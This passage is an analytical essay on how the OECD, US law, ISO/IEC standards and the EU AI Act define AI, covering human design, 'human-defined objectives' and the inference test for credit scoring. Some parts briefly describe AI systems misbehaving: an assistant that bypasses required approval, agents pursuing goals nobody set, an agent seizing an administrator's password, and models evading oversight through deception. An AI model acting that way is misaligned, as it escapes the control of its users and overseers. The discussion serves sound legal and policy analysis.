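Hand-written programs are more like the kettle, though not identical to it. As the OECD points out, the rules that engineers gave Deep Blue were enough for it to play legal moves but not good ones. It found good moves largely by calculating how the game might continue. Its engineers chose the method of calculation but not the resulting moves.

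Responsibility is probably the best reason for a definition of AI to mention designers. In evidence to the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, a witness described AI technologies as "the results of human choices, human decisions and human practices", beginning with the choice of which problem to solve. That is a fair account of how projects begin, but an organisation can be answerable for a system it did not design. For example, an employer that buys a program to sort job applications may have to answer for unfair rejections. The EU AI Act puts many of its duties on the "provider", the person or organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A company that let software do all the design work would still be a provider.

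Four unusual cases show how far the claims can diverge.

| Case | Did a person start it? | Did people choose its properties? | Is a person or company answerable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model built largely by other models | Yes | Some, and fewer as models do more of the work | Yes, the provider |
| System made by aliens | No | No | Only someone who puts it to use on Earth |
| Computer made of living neurons | Yes | Those of the apparatus, but not those of the cells | Yes, the provider |
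| Simulated human brain | Yes | Those of the simulator, but not those of the brain | Probably the provider |

### Models that build other models

Researchers have already used software to find new learning methods. Lehman (2025), commenting in *Nature*, describes a two-layer system by Oh and colleagues. In the lower layer, a learning algorithm teaches neural networks to play Atari video games. In the upper layer, another network changes that algorithm according to how well those networks play. With enough computing power, the system found algorithms that beat several designed by people, even on some tests outside its training. People still had to set up the two layers and choose the games. Lehman does not think the result means that algorithms will soon remove human guidance from AI design.

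In June 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* that it was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's production codebase, up from low single digits in February 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. One engineer had not written a line of code in five months. Anthropic also reported that its engineers shipped eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. However, the company acknowledges that counting lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, as HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* notes. Engineers still direct and review Claude's work.

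These figures measure who wrote the code, not who designed the models. An architect can design a house without building it, and an engineer who tells Claude what a program should do and checks the result has arguably designed the program. The 80% also covers the whole production codebase, some of which may have nothing to do with training models.

All of these figures are Anthropic's own. When it published them, the company was valued at almost $1 trillion and was preparing to go public, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune*, so it had a commercial reason to present its models as powerful. Some critics doubted the company's larger claim that AI might soon improve itself, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*.

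Anthropic writes "We are not there yet" about an AI system that designs its own successor fully autonomously, an outcome it considers possible but not inevitable. In a passage quoted in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), it suggests that if that happened, each version of Claude could build the next "without human involvement". Scientific American describes the same prospect as systems building their successors with "little human input". The difference matters for the expert group's phrase because a person who still approves the plan for a new model might count as one of its designers.

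People might design a model that designs a second without their involvement, and the second might then design a third. People would have started this chain, but they would not have chosen a property that first appeared when the second model designed the third, just as a company's founder does not choose a product that employees invent after her death.

The third model would not be AI on a strict reading of "designed by humans". The 2019 footnote would not clearly help, because people would no longer be using AI to improve their own designs. Anthropic warns that full self-improvement might increase the risk of humans losing control over AI systems, so legislators would especially want their rules to cover such a model. A court might avoid this absurd result by reading "designed" loosely. The expert group wrote its definition for its own ethics guidelines and policy recommendations, and the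 AI Act does not use the phrase, so the problem mainly concerns anyone who might copy it into a statute.

### Aliens, living neurons and simulated brains

Bui (2025), in the preprint *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, objects to the usual meaning of "artificial" as "made by humans". Bui imagines that people discover an alien species able to build intelligent machines. It would be odd to deny that these machines were AI merely because no human had made them. Bui therefore proposes that a thing is artificial if any maker created it intentionally, for certain tasks, and in a way that lets the maker interpret it and how it operates.

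Bui admits that this definition is provisional and tests it on ants that farm fungus. The farm may seem artificial because the ants made it and it serves a purpose, but people may be reading that purpose into the ants' natural behaviour. Bui leaves open whether the farm is artificial.

The alien software example has little practical relevance to legislation, but it shows that the maker of something artificial need not be human. Bui's replacement definition is harder to apply to more ordinary cases. When one model builds another, the second is artificial only if the first has intentions, which is much harder to establish than which model built the other. The requirement that makers can interpret what they make also fits neural networks poorly. The expert group uses the term "black-box AI" for systems when nobody can trace why they made certain decisions. On a strict reading of Bui's definition,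 such a system might not be artificial.

A computer made of living neurons is a less remote possibility. Its makers grow nerve cells on a chip, and electrodes send signals to the cells and record how they respond. People design the chip and choose the signals, but the cells' ability to respond and adapt evolved. The Commission's guidelines treat biological or organic systems as machine-based "so long as they provide computational capacity", so such a device could meet that part of the AI Act's definition. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

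If living cells can be part of a machine, the word "designed" becomes more important. Many scientists think that the human brain computes, so computational capacity alone would not distinguish a device that uses a dish of neurons from a person. The ordinary meaning of "machine" helps distinguish them, but the clearest difference is that only the device was designed. The definition can make this distinction without specifying that the designer is human.

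The guidelines do not discuss a simulated human brain. Suppose engineers one day scan a person's brain in enough detail to reproduce its activity in software. The result would be machine-based, since it would run on a computer. The engineers would have designed the scanner and the simulation software, but they would not have chosen the simulated brain's memories, temper or skill at chess, and they might not understand how the neural connections they copied produce any of these.

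Language models are a partial precedent, because developers don't plan each sentence a model writes but train it to imitate how people write. If that makes the developers the model's designers, then engineers who simulate a brain would seem to be its designers too. Yet many people would hesitate to say that engineers had designed a copy of somebody's mind, and some would ask whether the copy was responsible for its own actions. A definition of AI cannot settle this by specifying who built the computer.

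### Autonomy that nobody designed

Until 2023, the OECD's definition described AI systems as "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The revision that removed "human-defined" from the description of their objectives also replaced this wording with the statement that different systems "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment". The OECD explained that readers might have taken the old wording to mean that a single system's autonomy changes over time, rather than that autonomy differs between systems. It gave no reason for dropping "designed", which may have been removed only because the rest of the phrase was.

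The European Union (2024) kept the older wording in its AI Act, which defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The Act therefore still has the ambiguity that the OECD wanted to remove, arguably in a worse form, because its sentence is about one system. Unlike the expert group's phrase, the Act's wording does not specify who designs the system, so one designed by another model or by aliens could qualify.

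Read literally, though, the Act requires somebody to have planned the autonomy. Suppose a company builds an assistant that suggests changes to a customer database and waits for an employee to approve each one. The assistant then finds a way to make changes without approval, which nobody intended. It would very probably still be an AI system under the Act, because the threshold for autonomy is low. The Commission's guidelines require only "some degree of independence of action", which a system has if its design lets it generate an output that no person manually controls or exactly specifies. The assistant already did that when it suggested changes, so it does not matter for the definition that nobody designed its further autonomy.

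There would be a real gap in coverage only if a system designed to work solely under full manual control began to act independently. Such a case is hard to construct. The guidelines treat the capacity to infer as the key to autonomy, and a machine that an operator controls entirely by hand does not need to infer anything. If it starts moving by itself, the cause is more likely to be a fault than intelligence.

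The word "designed" could cause more trouble once a system is within the Act's scope. The guidelines call the level of autonomy important for providers to consider when planning human oversight. A provider that considered only the autonomy it had designed would prepare for an assistant that waits for approval, although its customers need protection from one that acts without it. The OECD raises a similar difficulty about systems that continue to learn after deployment. Later changes may invalidate earlier safety assurances, so developers need assurances that cover every future version, which are much harder to obtain than those for a system that stays the same.

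Another part of the Act's definition allows for properties that nobody planned, since a system's objectives may be implicit and may arise from its training data. Legislators could treat autonomy the same way by following the OECD and referring to the autonomy a system has, whether or not anyone designed it.

### Tracing development back to a person

In its 2024 memorandum, the OECD maintains that a system's objectives and development "can always be traced back to a human" who started the development process, even when the objectives are implicit. This responds to the suggestion that humans are dropping out of AI development. The OECD concedes, however, that some systems develop implicit sub-objectives and sometimes set objectives for other systems.

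The claim that AI can be traced back to people is very probably true of systems that exist today. It would also be true of a future Claude model that an earlier one had built without human involvement, because people at Anthropic started the series. Only something like Bui's aliens could refute it. But every kettle and spreadsheet can also be traced back to a person, so traceability doesn't help decide which products are AI. It also doesn't establish that anyone chose or could have foreseen what a system does.

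Defining AI as something humans design also leaves open which person should answer for harm. A chatbot's development involves the engineers who planned its training, the managers who approved it, the people who rated its answers, and the many people who wrote the text it learned from. If a hospital then adapts the chatbot for its patients, the hospital's staff are involved too. The OECD writes that responsibility "ultimately rests with humans", but it intentionally left liability out of its definition and leaves regulation to individual countries. Legislators can deal with this by naming a responsible party, as the EU does with the provider. Whether a person or a model did the designing then matters much less.

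## Whose objectives: the phrase "human-defined" and its removal

In 2019, the OECD countries agreed on a definition of an AI system as one that works "for a given set of human-defined objectives". They removed "human-defined" four years later, but the phrase remains in American federal law and in an international technical standard. The change may affect whether a system that pursues a goal nobody gave it counts as AI, and there would be good reason for a safety rule to cover such a system.

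### The wordings of 2019 and 2023

Both definitions belong to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which sets out non-binding principles for governments and for anyone who builds or runs AI. The official text now contains only the newer wording, but Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries* preserve the older one.

| Part of the definition | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
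| Objectives | "for a given set of human-defined objectives" | "for explicit or implicit objectives" |
| Operation | "can" make | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate" |
| Results | "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" |
| Surroundings | "influencing real or virtual environments" | "that can influence physical or virtual environments" |
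| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" |

The OECD justified the new wording by citing a scientific consensus that objectives may be explicit or implicit. An objective is explicit if a developer programs it directly. It is implicit if it follows from rules that a person wrote, or if the system can learn new objectives. This consensus explains why the OECD added "explicit or implicit" better than it explains why the OECD deleted "human-defined". The definition could have included both phrases, since a person who writes rules for a self-driving car has arguably defined its objective without stating it. Learned objectives are a better reason for the deletion, but the OECD mentions them only in passing and does not discuss whether the old phrase excluded systems that learn them.

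The reference to input is new. Input includes rules as well as data, and either people or machines may provide it. In an image-recognition system, for instance, the input is a picture's pixels, which a neural network processes to arrive at a label. The verb "infers" has become important in EU law, where it helps to distinguish AI from other software.

The OECD calls the addition of "content" a clarification rather than an extension to programs that generate text, images and video, because it regards content as technically a subset of predictions, recommendations and decisions. The words "such as" probably matter more in the long run, because they turn the closed list of 2019 into a list of examples, so a new type of output would not require another amendment.

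The OECD replaced "real" with "physical" because the contrast between real and virtual environments suggested that virtual ones are not real. It points out that a virtual environment accepts real actions from a system and sends real inputs back. "Adaptiveness" covers systems that keep changing after release, such as voice recognition that adjusts to its user.

### Who made the change

The 2019 text drew on the work of an informal group of more than 50 experts from government, industry, trade unions, universities and civil society, who met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The revision was quicker. In 2023, while preparing a report on the recommendation's first five years, representatives of the member countries decided to update the definition urgently, before finishing the report. The OECD's Digital Policy Committee and its Working Party on AI Governance approved a draft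 in a joint session on 16 October 2023, and the OECD Council adopted it on 8 November. The committee approved the explanatory memorandum in December, and the OECD published it in March 2024.

The OECD said it acted then to keep the definition technically accurate after the arrival of generative AI, and to align its wording with laws and policies being prepared in places including the European Union and Japan. The influence was probably mutual. The European Parliament referred to "explicit or implicit objectives" in its June 2023 position on the AI Act, five months before the OECD Council did.

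The OECD's official summary of the revision describes the new wording as "clarifying" the objectives. If the countries meant that literally, they did not think they were extending the definition to systems that the 2019 version left out.

### Four kinds of objective

In the explanatory memorandum, the OECD distinguishes four kinds of objective, which may overlap in one system. It calls an objective "explicit and human-defined" if the developer encodes it directly. For example, developers might give a chess program a numerical score to maximise, with a win earning the highest score.

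Objectives may also be implicit in rules. A driving system might have a rule to stop at red lights. The designer wrote the rule to prevent accidents and comply with the law, but neither aim appears in the system.

In other systems, objectives are implicit in the training data. A large language model learns to imitate human writing, and it may pick up aims from that writing that no engineer has identified.

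An objective may not be fully known in advance. A recommender system can start with little information about a user's preferences and gradually build a model of them from the user's feedback.

Only the chess program has an objective that the memorandum labels "human-defined". The 2019 definition would be extremely narrow if it covered nothing else, but it can be read more broadly. The designer of the driving system also chose its objective, though without writing it down. The recommender is a less clear case, because its users have preferences but are not trying to define anything when they pick a film. The language model is the most doubtful of the four, because the people who wrote its training text were mostly arguing, selling or telling stories, and did not intend to set a goal for a machine.

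However, the same language model also has an explicit objective. The OECD notes that developers give such models the objective of predicting the next word, and that they train chatbots such as ChatGPT further using human feedback. People defined both tasks. Whether a chatbot's objectives are human-defined therefore depends on whether "objectives" means the tasks its developers set during training or the aims it shows in use.

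An objective that people define may also fail to express what they want. Suppose the developers of a video site set its recommender to maximise viewing time because they assume that people watch what they enjoy. The system may then recommend videos that people find hard to stop watching and later regret watching. This gap between a system's stated objective and its designers' intent is called misalignment. The 2019 definition still covers such a system, because people defined its objective, even though they defined it badly.

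The 2019 wording is harder to apply to a system that learns a different objective from the one its developers stated. For example, developers might reward a program for finding the exit of a maze, but train it only on mazes with the exit in the north-east corner. The program may learn to go north-east, and continue to do so in mazes where the exit is somewhere else. It would then be following an objective that no human defined, even though the developers stated the right one.

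### How the new wording spread

The OECD (2024) reported to its Council that the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights had both adopted the updated definition. The AI Act did adopt the updated wording on objectives, but it kept the older wording on autonomy. Its wording on objectives was a change for the EU, because the European Commission's original 2021 proposal had referred to "human-defined objectives".

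Several American states have also adopted the new wording. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 (as first passed), the general definition of AI that California adopted in 2024, and the AI law that Texas passed in 2025 all refer to a system's explicit or implicit objectives.

By December 2023, the OECD's 38 members and eight other countries, including Brazil, Egypt and Singapore, had adhered to the recommendation. Adherence does not oblige them to copy its definition into their laws. Among the members, South Korea and Japan have AI laws that define AI at least partly by reference to humans, and United States federal law still contains the phrase "human-defined", which the OECD removed.

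### Where "human-defined" remains

The federal definition is in section 9401 of title 15, part of the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024). It dates from January 2021 and covers machine-based systems that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence a real or virtual environment "for a given set of human-defined objectives". This part of the definition is almost identical to the OECD's 2019 wording.

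Congress added a sentence saying that AI systems use "machine and human-based inputs" to perceive their environments, turn these perceptions into models through automated analysis, and use the models to formulate options. People appear twice in the American definition, as the source of objectives and as a source of inputs. If "and" means that a system must have both kinds of input, software that monitors a turbine only through sensors might not qualify as AI. A court could avoid this by counting the code and rules that people put into the software as human input, as the OECD does.

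Congress does not appear to have amended the definition. The official 2024 edition of the code lists only the 2021 act as its source, and a later copy in a legal database, Counsel Stack's *Definitions*, shows no change up to Public Law 119-102. Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety adopted the definition on 30 October 2023, nine days before the OECD Council dropped "human-defined". Donald Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025, but his own order on AI, issued three days later, uses the same definition.

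The statute applies the definition only to its own chapter, which mainly organises federal support for AI research. If the wording leaves out some systems, the likely result so far is confusion about the scope of a research programme. The consequences would be greater if Congress reused the definition in a law that required safety tests.

The phrase also appears in an international standard, ISO/IEC 22989, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022). It defines an AI system as an "engineered system" that generates outputs such as content, forecasts, recommendations and decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". Earlier ISO vocabulary had described AI through functions associated with human intelligence. In this definition, people set the system's objectives instead of serving as the standard for intelligence. The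 definition also listed "content" as an output more than a year before the OECD's did.

ISO/IEC has worked on two amendments, and so far neither has altered this definition. Between August and November 2025, national standards bodies voted on a draft about generative AI, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025). The draft adds terms such as "large language model" and "foundation model". It defines a generative AI system as a type of AI system, so the requirement of human-defined objectives would also apply to generative AI systems. Publication of the European version is planned for March 2027. In October 2025, ISO/IEC registered a second project, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology — Amendment 2*, whose title does not indicate its subject.

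The draft on generative AI also describes AI alignment as the effort to ensure that the use and outcomes of AI systems match people's values and expectations. A standard can include both human-defined objectives and alignment without contradiction, because a system can follow an objective that people defined and still produce results they dislike.

### Systems that pursue goals nobody set

Critics of the old wording can argue that it excludes systems with goals of their own. Read literally, the definition requires a system's objectives to be human-defined. A system that acquired an objective no person defined, and produced its outputs to pursue it, would no longer meet that requirement. It would then not legally count as AI, and a company might escape a safety rule precisely because its system had stopped doing what people wanted.

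The argument also applies to real machines. In an experiment with the video game CoinRun, researchers trained agents on levels where the coin they had to collect was always at the far end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ignored it and ran to the far end, a goal nobody had given them.

The phrase can also be read to cover any system that people first gave a goal, whatever the system does later. The word "can" supports this reading. Both the OECD's old definition and the American statute describe a system that *can* make predictions or decisions for human-defined objectives, and a system keeps that capacity even if it sometimes does something else. For example, an agent that breaks into another company's computers can still write a program for its user.

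Many unassigned goals also arise from assigned ones. For example, an agent asked to repair software might try to obtain an administrator's password, which nobody told it to do, because the password would make the repair easier. Goals like this are among the "implicit sub-objectives" that the OECD still traces back to a person.

Biden's executive order offers some further evidence of how officials understood the American wording. It used the definition with "human-defined objectives", but the dangerous models it singled out included those that could permit "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". If a system stopped being AI once it pursued its own goals, the order would have missed some of the cases this clause seems to have been written for. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a person could deliberately build a model to deceive its overseers,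 and a president's order does not settle what Congress meant almost three years earlier.

The broader reading of the American statute is stronger. It fits the text at least as well as the literal reading, avoids an absurd result, and agrees with the OECD's description of its revision as a clarification. A court that reads statutes narrowly might still accept the literal argument, but the argument seems unlikely to succeed for any system on the market today.

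The ISO/IEC standard is more vulnerable to the literal argument because its definition does not contain "can". It describes a system that *generates* outputs for human-defined objectives, which sounds more like what the system is doing than what it is able to do. The standard also defines an AI agent as an automated entity that acts "to achieve its goals", without specifying who set them. It defines autonomy as the ability of a system to modify its intended domain of use or its goal without outside intervention, control or oversight. A goal must exist before a system can modify it, so an autonomous system in this sense may well have started with a goal from its makers.

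A literal reader could reply that the standard may use "autonomous" only for machines that have gone beyond being AI systems. Its notes describe AI systems as having varying levels of automation, which the standard defines as functioning without human intervention under specified conditions, and do not mention autonomy. More likely, the drafters never considered what happens to the definition when a goal changes. The broader reading still seems preferable, but by a smaller margin than for the statute. The standard is also not a law, so a gap in it would have legal force only where a regulation or contract refers to the standard.

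Neither text fits well with a system that never received a goal from a person, such as a model whose training objective another model wrote without anyone reviewing it. People may have started the process, but they did not define that objective. The reading that brings other systems under the definition works poorly here because it requires a human-defined objective at the start. The 2023 wording easily covers such a model, since it applies regardless of who set the objective or whether anyone did.

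### What the deletion cost

Deleting "human-defined" did not make simple devices harder to exclude, because the phrase did not exclude them in the first place. Nearly any device can be said to have an explicit or implicit objective. A thermostat keeps a room at a certain temperature, and a calculator gives correct sums. People defined these objectives much more completely than they define those of a language model. If anything, "human-defined" fitted ordinary software best and became less apt as systems became harder to predict. To exclude simple devices, the definition has to rely on its requirement that a system infer how to produce its outputs.

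When the OECD removed "human-defined", it dropped the statement that a system's goals come from people. Krafft and colleagues had recommended the 2019 definition partly because it made clear that goals do not originate in the machine, and the High-Level Expert Group had written in 2018 that AI systems do not define their own goals. Such a statement is useful in public debate, where people may imagine that software has ambitions. It is less useful as a condition in a legal definition, because a system that turned out to set its own goals would fall outside the law.

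Lawmakers who want people to keep control of what AI systems pursue can require it in a rule separate from the definition. The OECD moved in this direction in May 2024, six months after it deleted "human-defined", when its Council revised the principles in the rest of the recommendation. The OECD now recommends mechanisms for people to override, repair or safely decommission systems that risk causing undue harm or show undesired behaviour, regardless of who set the systems' goals.

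## Autonomy and inference: how EU law separates AI from other software

The EU AI Act separates AI from ordinary software mainly by requiring that a system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The definition in Article 3(1) does not mention people, but Recital 12, a paragraph of the preamble that explains it, describes their role as limited. Under the recital, an AI system has some independence from human involvement, and software that runs on "rules defined solely by natural persons" is not AI.

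The Act requires the European Commission to explain how to apply this definition. The Commission released guidelines in February 2025 and formally adopted them on 29 July 2025. Critics mainly object that the guidelines' examples of what is and isn't AI are hard to reconcile.

### The seven elements

The European Commission divides the definition into seven elements, most of which exclude almost nothing.

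| Element | The Commission's reading | Software it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| "machine-based system" | Developed with machines and run on them | None |
| "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Some independence from human involvement | Systems that people operate entirely by hand |
| "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | Ability to keep learning in use, which is optional | None |
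| "explicit or implicit objectives" | Goals that developers encode, or that one can deduce from the system's behaviour | Practically none |
| "infers [...] how to generate outputs" | Use of machine learning or of "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" | Most ordinary software |
| "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | Four broad kinds of output | Perhaps software that only describes data |
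| "can influence physical or virtual environments" | An active effect on the surroundings, including digital ones | Practically none |

A system does not need to show every element of the definition throughout its life. A spam filter that stopped learning when it went on sale still counts as AI because it learned during development.

The Commission distinguishes a system's objective from its "intended purpose". The objective is the goal of the task the system performs, such as telling reliable borrowers from unreliable ones. The intended purpose is the use the provider has in mind, such as helping a bank decide on loans, and it largely determines whether the Act treats a system as high-risk. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, calls this distinction "not wholly clear".

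Autonomy is a necessary but weak condition. In *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, Poretschkin (2026) shows that it is also ambiguous. If autonomy means that a program runs without a person operating it, payroll software has it, and the requirement does not help to identify AI. If software instead lacks autonomy whenever people have fixed its rules in advance, the requirement excludes payroll software, but only by repeating the test of inference. The Commission's own example favours the first meaning, because it treats an expert system, which applies knowledge that people wrote down, as independent enough to qualify.

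Shrishak (2025) complains in *EU's AI Act* that the Commission leaves open whether "varying levels" of autonomy include none at all. But the Commission excludes systems designed to work only under full manual control, which seems to rule out zero autonomy.

That leaves inference, which in machine learning ordinarily means running a finished model on new data. In the Act it also covers deriving "models or algorithms, or both, from inputs or data", which happens mostly while developers are building a system. A spam filter does both, working out during training which features of an email suggest spam and then applying what it has learned to new emails. Poretschkin cites the legal scholar Philipp Hacker, who considers inference the decisive element because conventional software can satisfy all the others.

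### Six examples

The Commission gives dozens of examples, and these six show where it draws the line.

| System | AI system? | Paragraph | The Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Yes | 33 | It learns patterns from emails that people have labelled |
| Language model | Yes | 36 | It learns from unlabelled text by predicting what comes next |
| Early medical expert system | Yes | 39 | It draws conclusions from knowledge that experts encoded |
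| Minimax chess program | No | 48 | It applies predefined rules and does not learn from data |
| Linear or logistic regression | Not when used to improve or speed up optimisation; otherwise disputed | 42 | It can infer, but does not go beyond "basic data processing" |
| Forecast by averages | No | 49–51 | A basic statistical rule can achieve the same performance |

The spam filter and the language model are easy to classify as AI because they learn from data. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg and colleagues, 2024) predicts that many programmers will never have to worry about the border between AI and other software, since most of the systems in question use some form of learning. The disputes are about hand-written software and old statistical methods.

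### Chess programs and medical expert systems

Minimax is a way of searching through possible moves. A chess program lists its own moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies and so on, up to a certain depth. It scores the final positions with a formula, for example by counting pieces, and assumes that each player will choose their best move. It then plays the move that leads to the best score it can force.

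In paragraph 39, the Commission lists "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that can make software AI, and minimax is a search method. But paragraph 48 excludes the minimax program because such programs apply predefined rules instead of learning from data. The early medical expert systems that the Commission counts as AI do not learn from data either. Their developers wrote down doctors' knowledge as rules, for instance that a fever with a stiff neck suggests meningitis, and the systems combine the rules that match a patient's symptoms.

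The two examples are hard to reconcile. An expert system can reach conclusions that nobody wrote down when it combines rules into a diagnosis for an unusual set of symptoms, but a chess program does this in almost every game, so that test would make both programs AI. Excluding programs because people wrote all their rules would rule out both. The Commission also refers to the excluded systems' limited capacity to "analyse patterns and adjust autonomously their output", but an early expert system doesn't adjust itself any more than a chess program does. Paragraph 55 also mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how they differ from the ones in paragraph 39.

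Part of the trouble is in recital 12, which excludes rules written solely by people but includes "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", for which people usually write the logic and supply the knowledge. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) argues that the Commission repeated and magnified this contradiction in its guidelines, and finds no obvious logic behind the Commission's choice of examples.

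Hermanns and colleagues, who are computer scientists and lawyers, proposed a stricter reading before the guidelines appeared. They emphasise the words "how to" in "infers how to generate outputs", and give the example of software that decides asylum claims. On their reading, this software is AI if it learned its method from data, but not if it applies human-written rules directly to each claim, however complex the rules are and however much depends on the result. A program that used pure logic to work out a method for deciding claims, and then applied it, would also be AI. But they doubt that such a program can exist, and the logicians they informally asked did not support the idea.

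Their reading is clear, and it explains why a chess program is not AI. However, it leaves the recital's "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" with almost nothing to cover, except perhaps expert systems, which Hermanns and colleagues leave to later interpretation. Legislators presumably named these approaches because they wanted to include some of them. But a very broad reading is no better because, as Hermanns and colleagues point out, one could describe every program ever written as using logic on a symbolic representation of its task.

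The legal scholar Christoph Krönke, whom they cite, argues from the Act's aims that it should cover complex rule-based systems, because these can pose risks typical of AI, such as a lack of transparency. A refused asylum seeker has the same interest in an explanation whether a rule or a trained model produced the refusal. One argument for excluding rule-based systems is that a lawyer can read and challenge a written rule much more easily than the weights of a neural network. That advantage shrinks as the number of rules grows, and a program with thousands of interacting rules may be as hard to follow as a trained model.

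### Old methods and poor performance

The Commission suggests that software may be only basic data processing if people have used it "in consolidated manner for many years". This comes close to making the AI effect a rule of interpretation, since a method could stop being AI by becoming familiar. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties objects in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) that the length of use should be irrelevant. The Commission also applies the idea inconsistently, since it expressly counts "early generation" expert systems as AI. However, it treats long use only as a possible indication, so a regulator could give it little weight.

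The ICCL also objects to excluding systems because of their performance. The Commission excludes any system whose performance a basic statistical rule could achieve, even if the system technically uses machine learning. Read literally, this would exempt a neural network that ranks job applicants no better than a crude formula does, although a regulator would have good reason to examine it. The Commission probably meant to exclude only simple forecasts like those in its examples, which are harmless. They include predicting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average and a shop's forecast of a product's sales from their mean. Developers often use such forecasts as a baseline for judging whether a more advanced model is worth having.

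The Commission excludes some uses of machine learning from the definition for another reason. It does not count a weather model as AI if the model uses machine learning to approximate the physics of clouds so that a conventional simulation runs faster, nor a satellite system that predicts network traffic to allocate bandwidth. In its view, such software makes a calculation more efficient but does not adjust a decision-making model "in an intelligent way". The exclusion therefore depends on what the learning is for, a condition that the definition does not mention.

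### Credit scoring

The dispute over regression has the largest practical consequences. Lenders commonly use logistic regression to estimate the probability p that an applicant will default:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Each x is a fact about the applicant, such as income, and each w is its weight. People choose the form of the equation, and a computer finds the weights and the constant b that best fit the records of earlier borrowers.

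The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI systems that "evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score" (quoted in DLA Piper, 2026). The list applies only to AI systems, which is the first general principle in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). If logistic regression is not AI, many credit scores will be exempt from duties that legislators wrote with credit scoring in mind. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* describes a sixteen-month postponement of these duties, which will now apply from 2 December 2027.

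Paragraph 42 is so badly worded that readers disagree about whether it excludes regression. It concerns systems that improve mathematical optimisation or speed up established methods "such as linear or logistic regression". On the day of publication, Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system*, reported that the Commission had excluded systems based on logistic regression. The ICCL and Shrishak think that the exclusion covers regression only when it speeds up a calculation, and that regression used to make decisions about people is AI. They rely on the Commission's distinction between making a system run more efficiently and adjusting its decision-making model. But a typical scorecard stays the same once the lender has built it, so their argument works only if finding the weights in the first place counts as an adjustment.

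Poretschkin adds that paragraph 42 contradicts the Act. The Commission writes that these models can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing, whereas according to recital 12 an AI system's capacity to infer does go beyond it. The drafting history gives some support to including regression. The Commission's 2021 proposal listed AI techniques in an annex, including general statistical methods, which critics thought would cover a great deal of conventional software. The Council of the EU replaced the annex in a compromise draft that named logistic regression as a form of machine learning. The final Act contains no such list, so legislators may not have still held this view. The narrow reading of the exclusion seems better, because weights that a computer finds in past records are fairly plainly a model derived from data.

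Poretschkin grades systems by what the data determine, to show how much depends on how people build a scorecard. At level 0, people specify everything. At level 1, people fix the form of an equation and the data determine the numbers, as in plain logistic regression. At level 2, the data also determine the choice among options that people listed in advance, such as which facts about a borrower to use. At level 3, the data shape the structure, such as the branches of a decision tree. At level 4, they also shape the features the system uses, as in deep neural networks. Poretschkin is confident that level 0 is not AI and that levels 3 and 4 can infer, but considers levels 1 and 2 unclear.

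Poretschkin then used logistic regression to build two scorecards from a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers. For one scorecard, a decision tree divided incomes and other facts into brackets, and an automated procedure chose which facts to include. For the other, people chose the brackets and facts after looking at summary statistics.

| | Mostly automated | Built by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Points for no payments 30–59 days late | 8 | 8 |
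| Points for one such payment | −13 | −14 |
| Points for two or more | −28 | −29 |
| Number of income brackets | 8 | 5 |
| Accuracy of ranking (AUROC) | 0.8517 | 0.8502 |
| Level of inference | 3 | 1 |

AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who did not default. The scorecards are nearly equal on this measure, and applicants would notice little difference between them. Yet under Poretschkin's analysis, the mostly automated scorecard is AI and the one built by hand may not be. The dataset is smaller than lenders normally use, but the legal point does not depend on its size.

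Human involvement therefore has different effects at different stages. According to the summary on Mondaq, having a loan officer review each score doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category, because human oversight is one of the duties for high-risk systems. An analyst who replaces the computer's brackets with her own while building the scorecard might take it out of the Act altogether. Poretschkin thinks that merging two similar brackets would not be enough, but that overruling them all would remove the capacity to infer. Lenders could exploit this distinction. One argument for it is that an analyst can explain brackets she chose herself. But the weights come from past lending in both cases, and so may any bias in them, so it is hard to justify strict duties for one scorecard and none for the other.

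### How the OECD reads similar wording

The Act follows the OECD's wording closely, but the OECD applies that wording to programs that the Commission excludes. It treats Deep Blue as an AI system, although Deep Blue used the same general kind of search as the Commission's chess program, in a much more powerful form. It attributes part of the system's intelligence to the engineers who supplied its knowledge and part to the "very complex reasoning" such a system may perform. It also lists game-playing systems, planning algorithms and "simple classifiers" among AI systems with explicit objectives. Logistic regression is a standard simple classifier, so a credit scorecard would very probably count as well.

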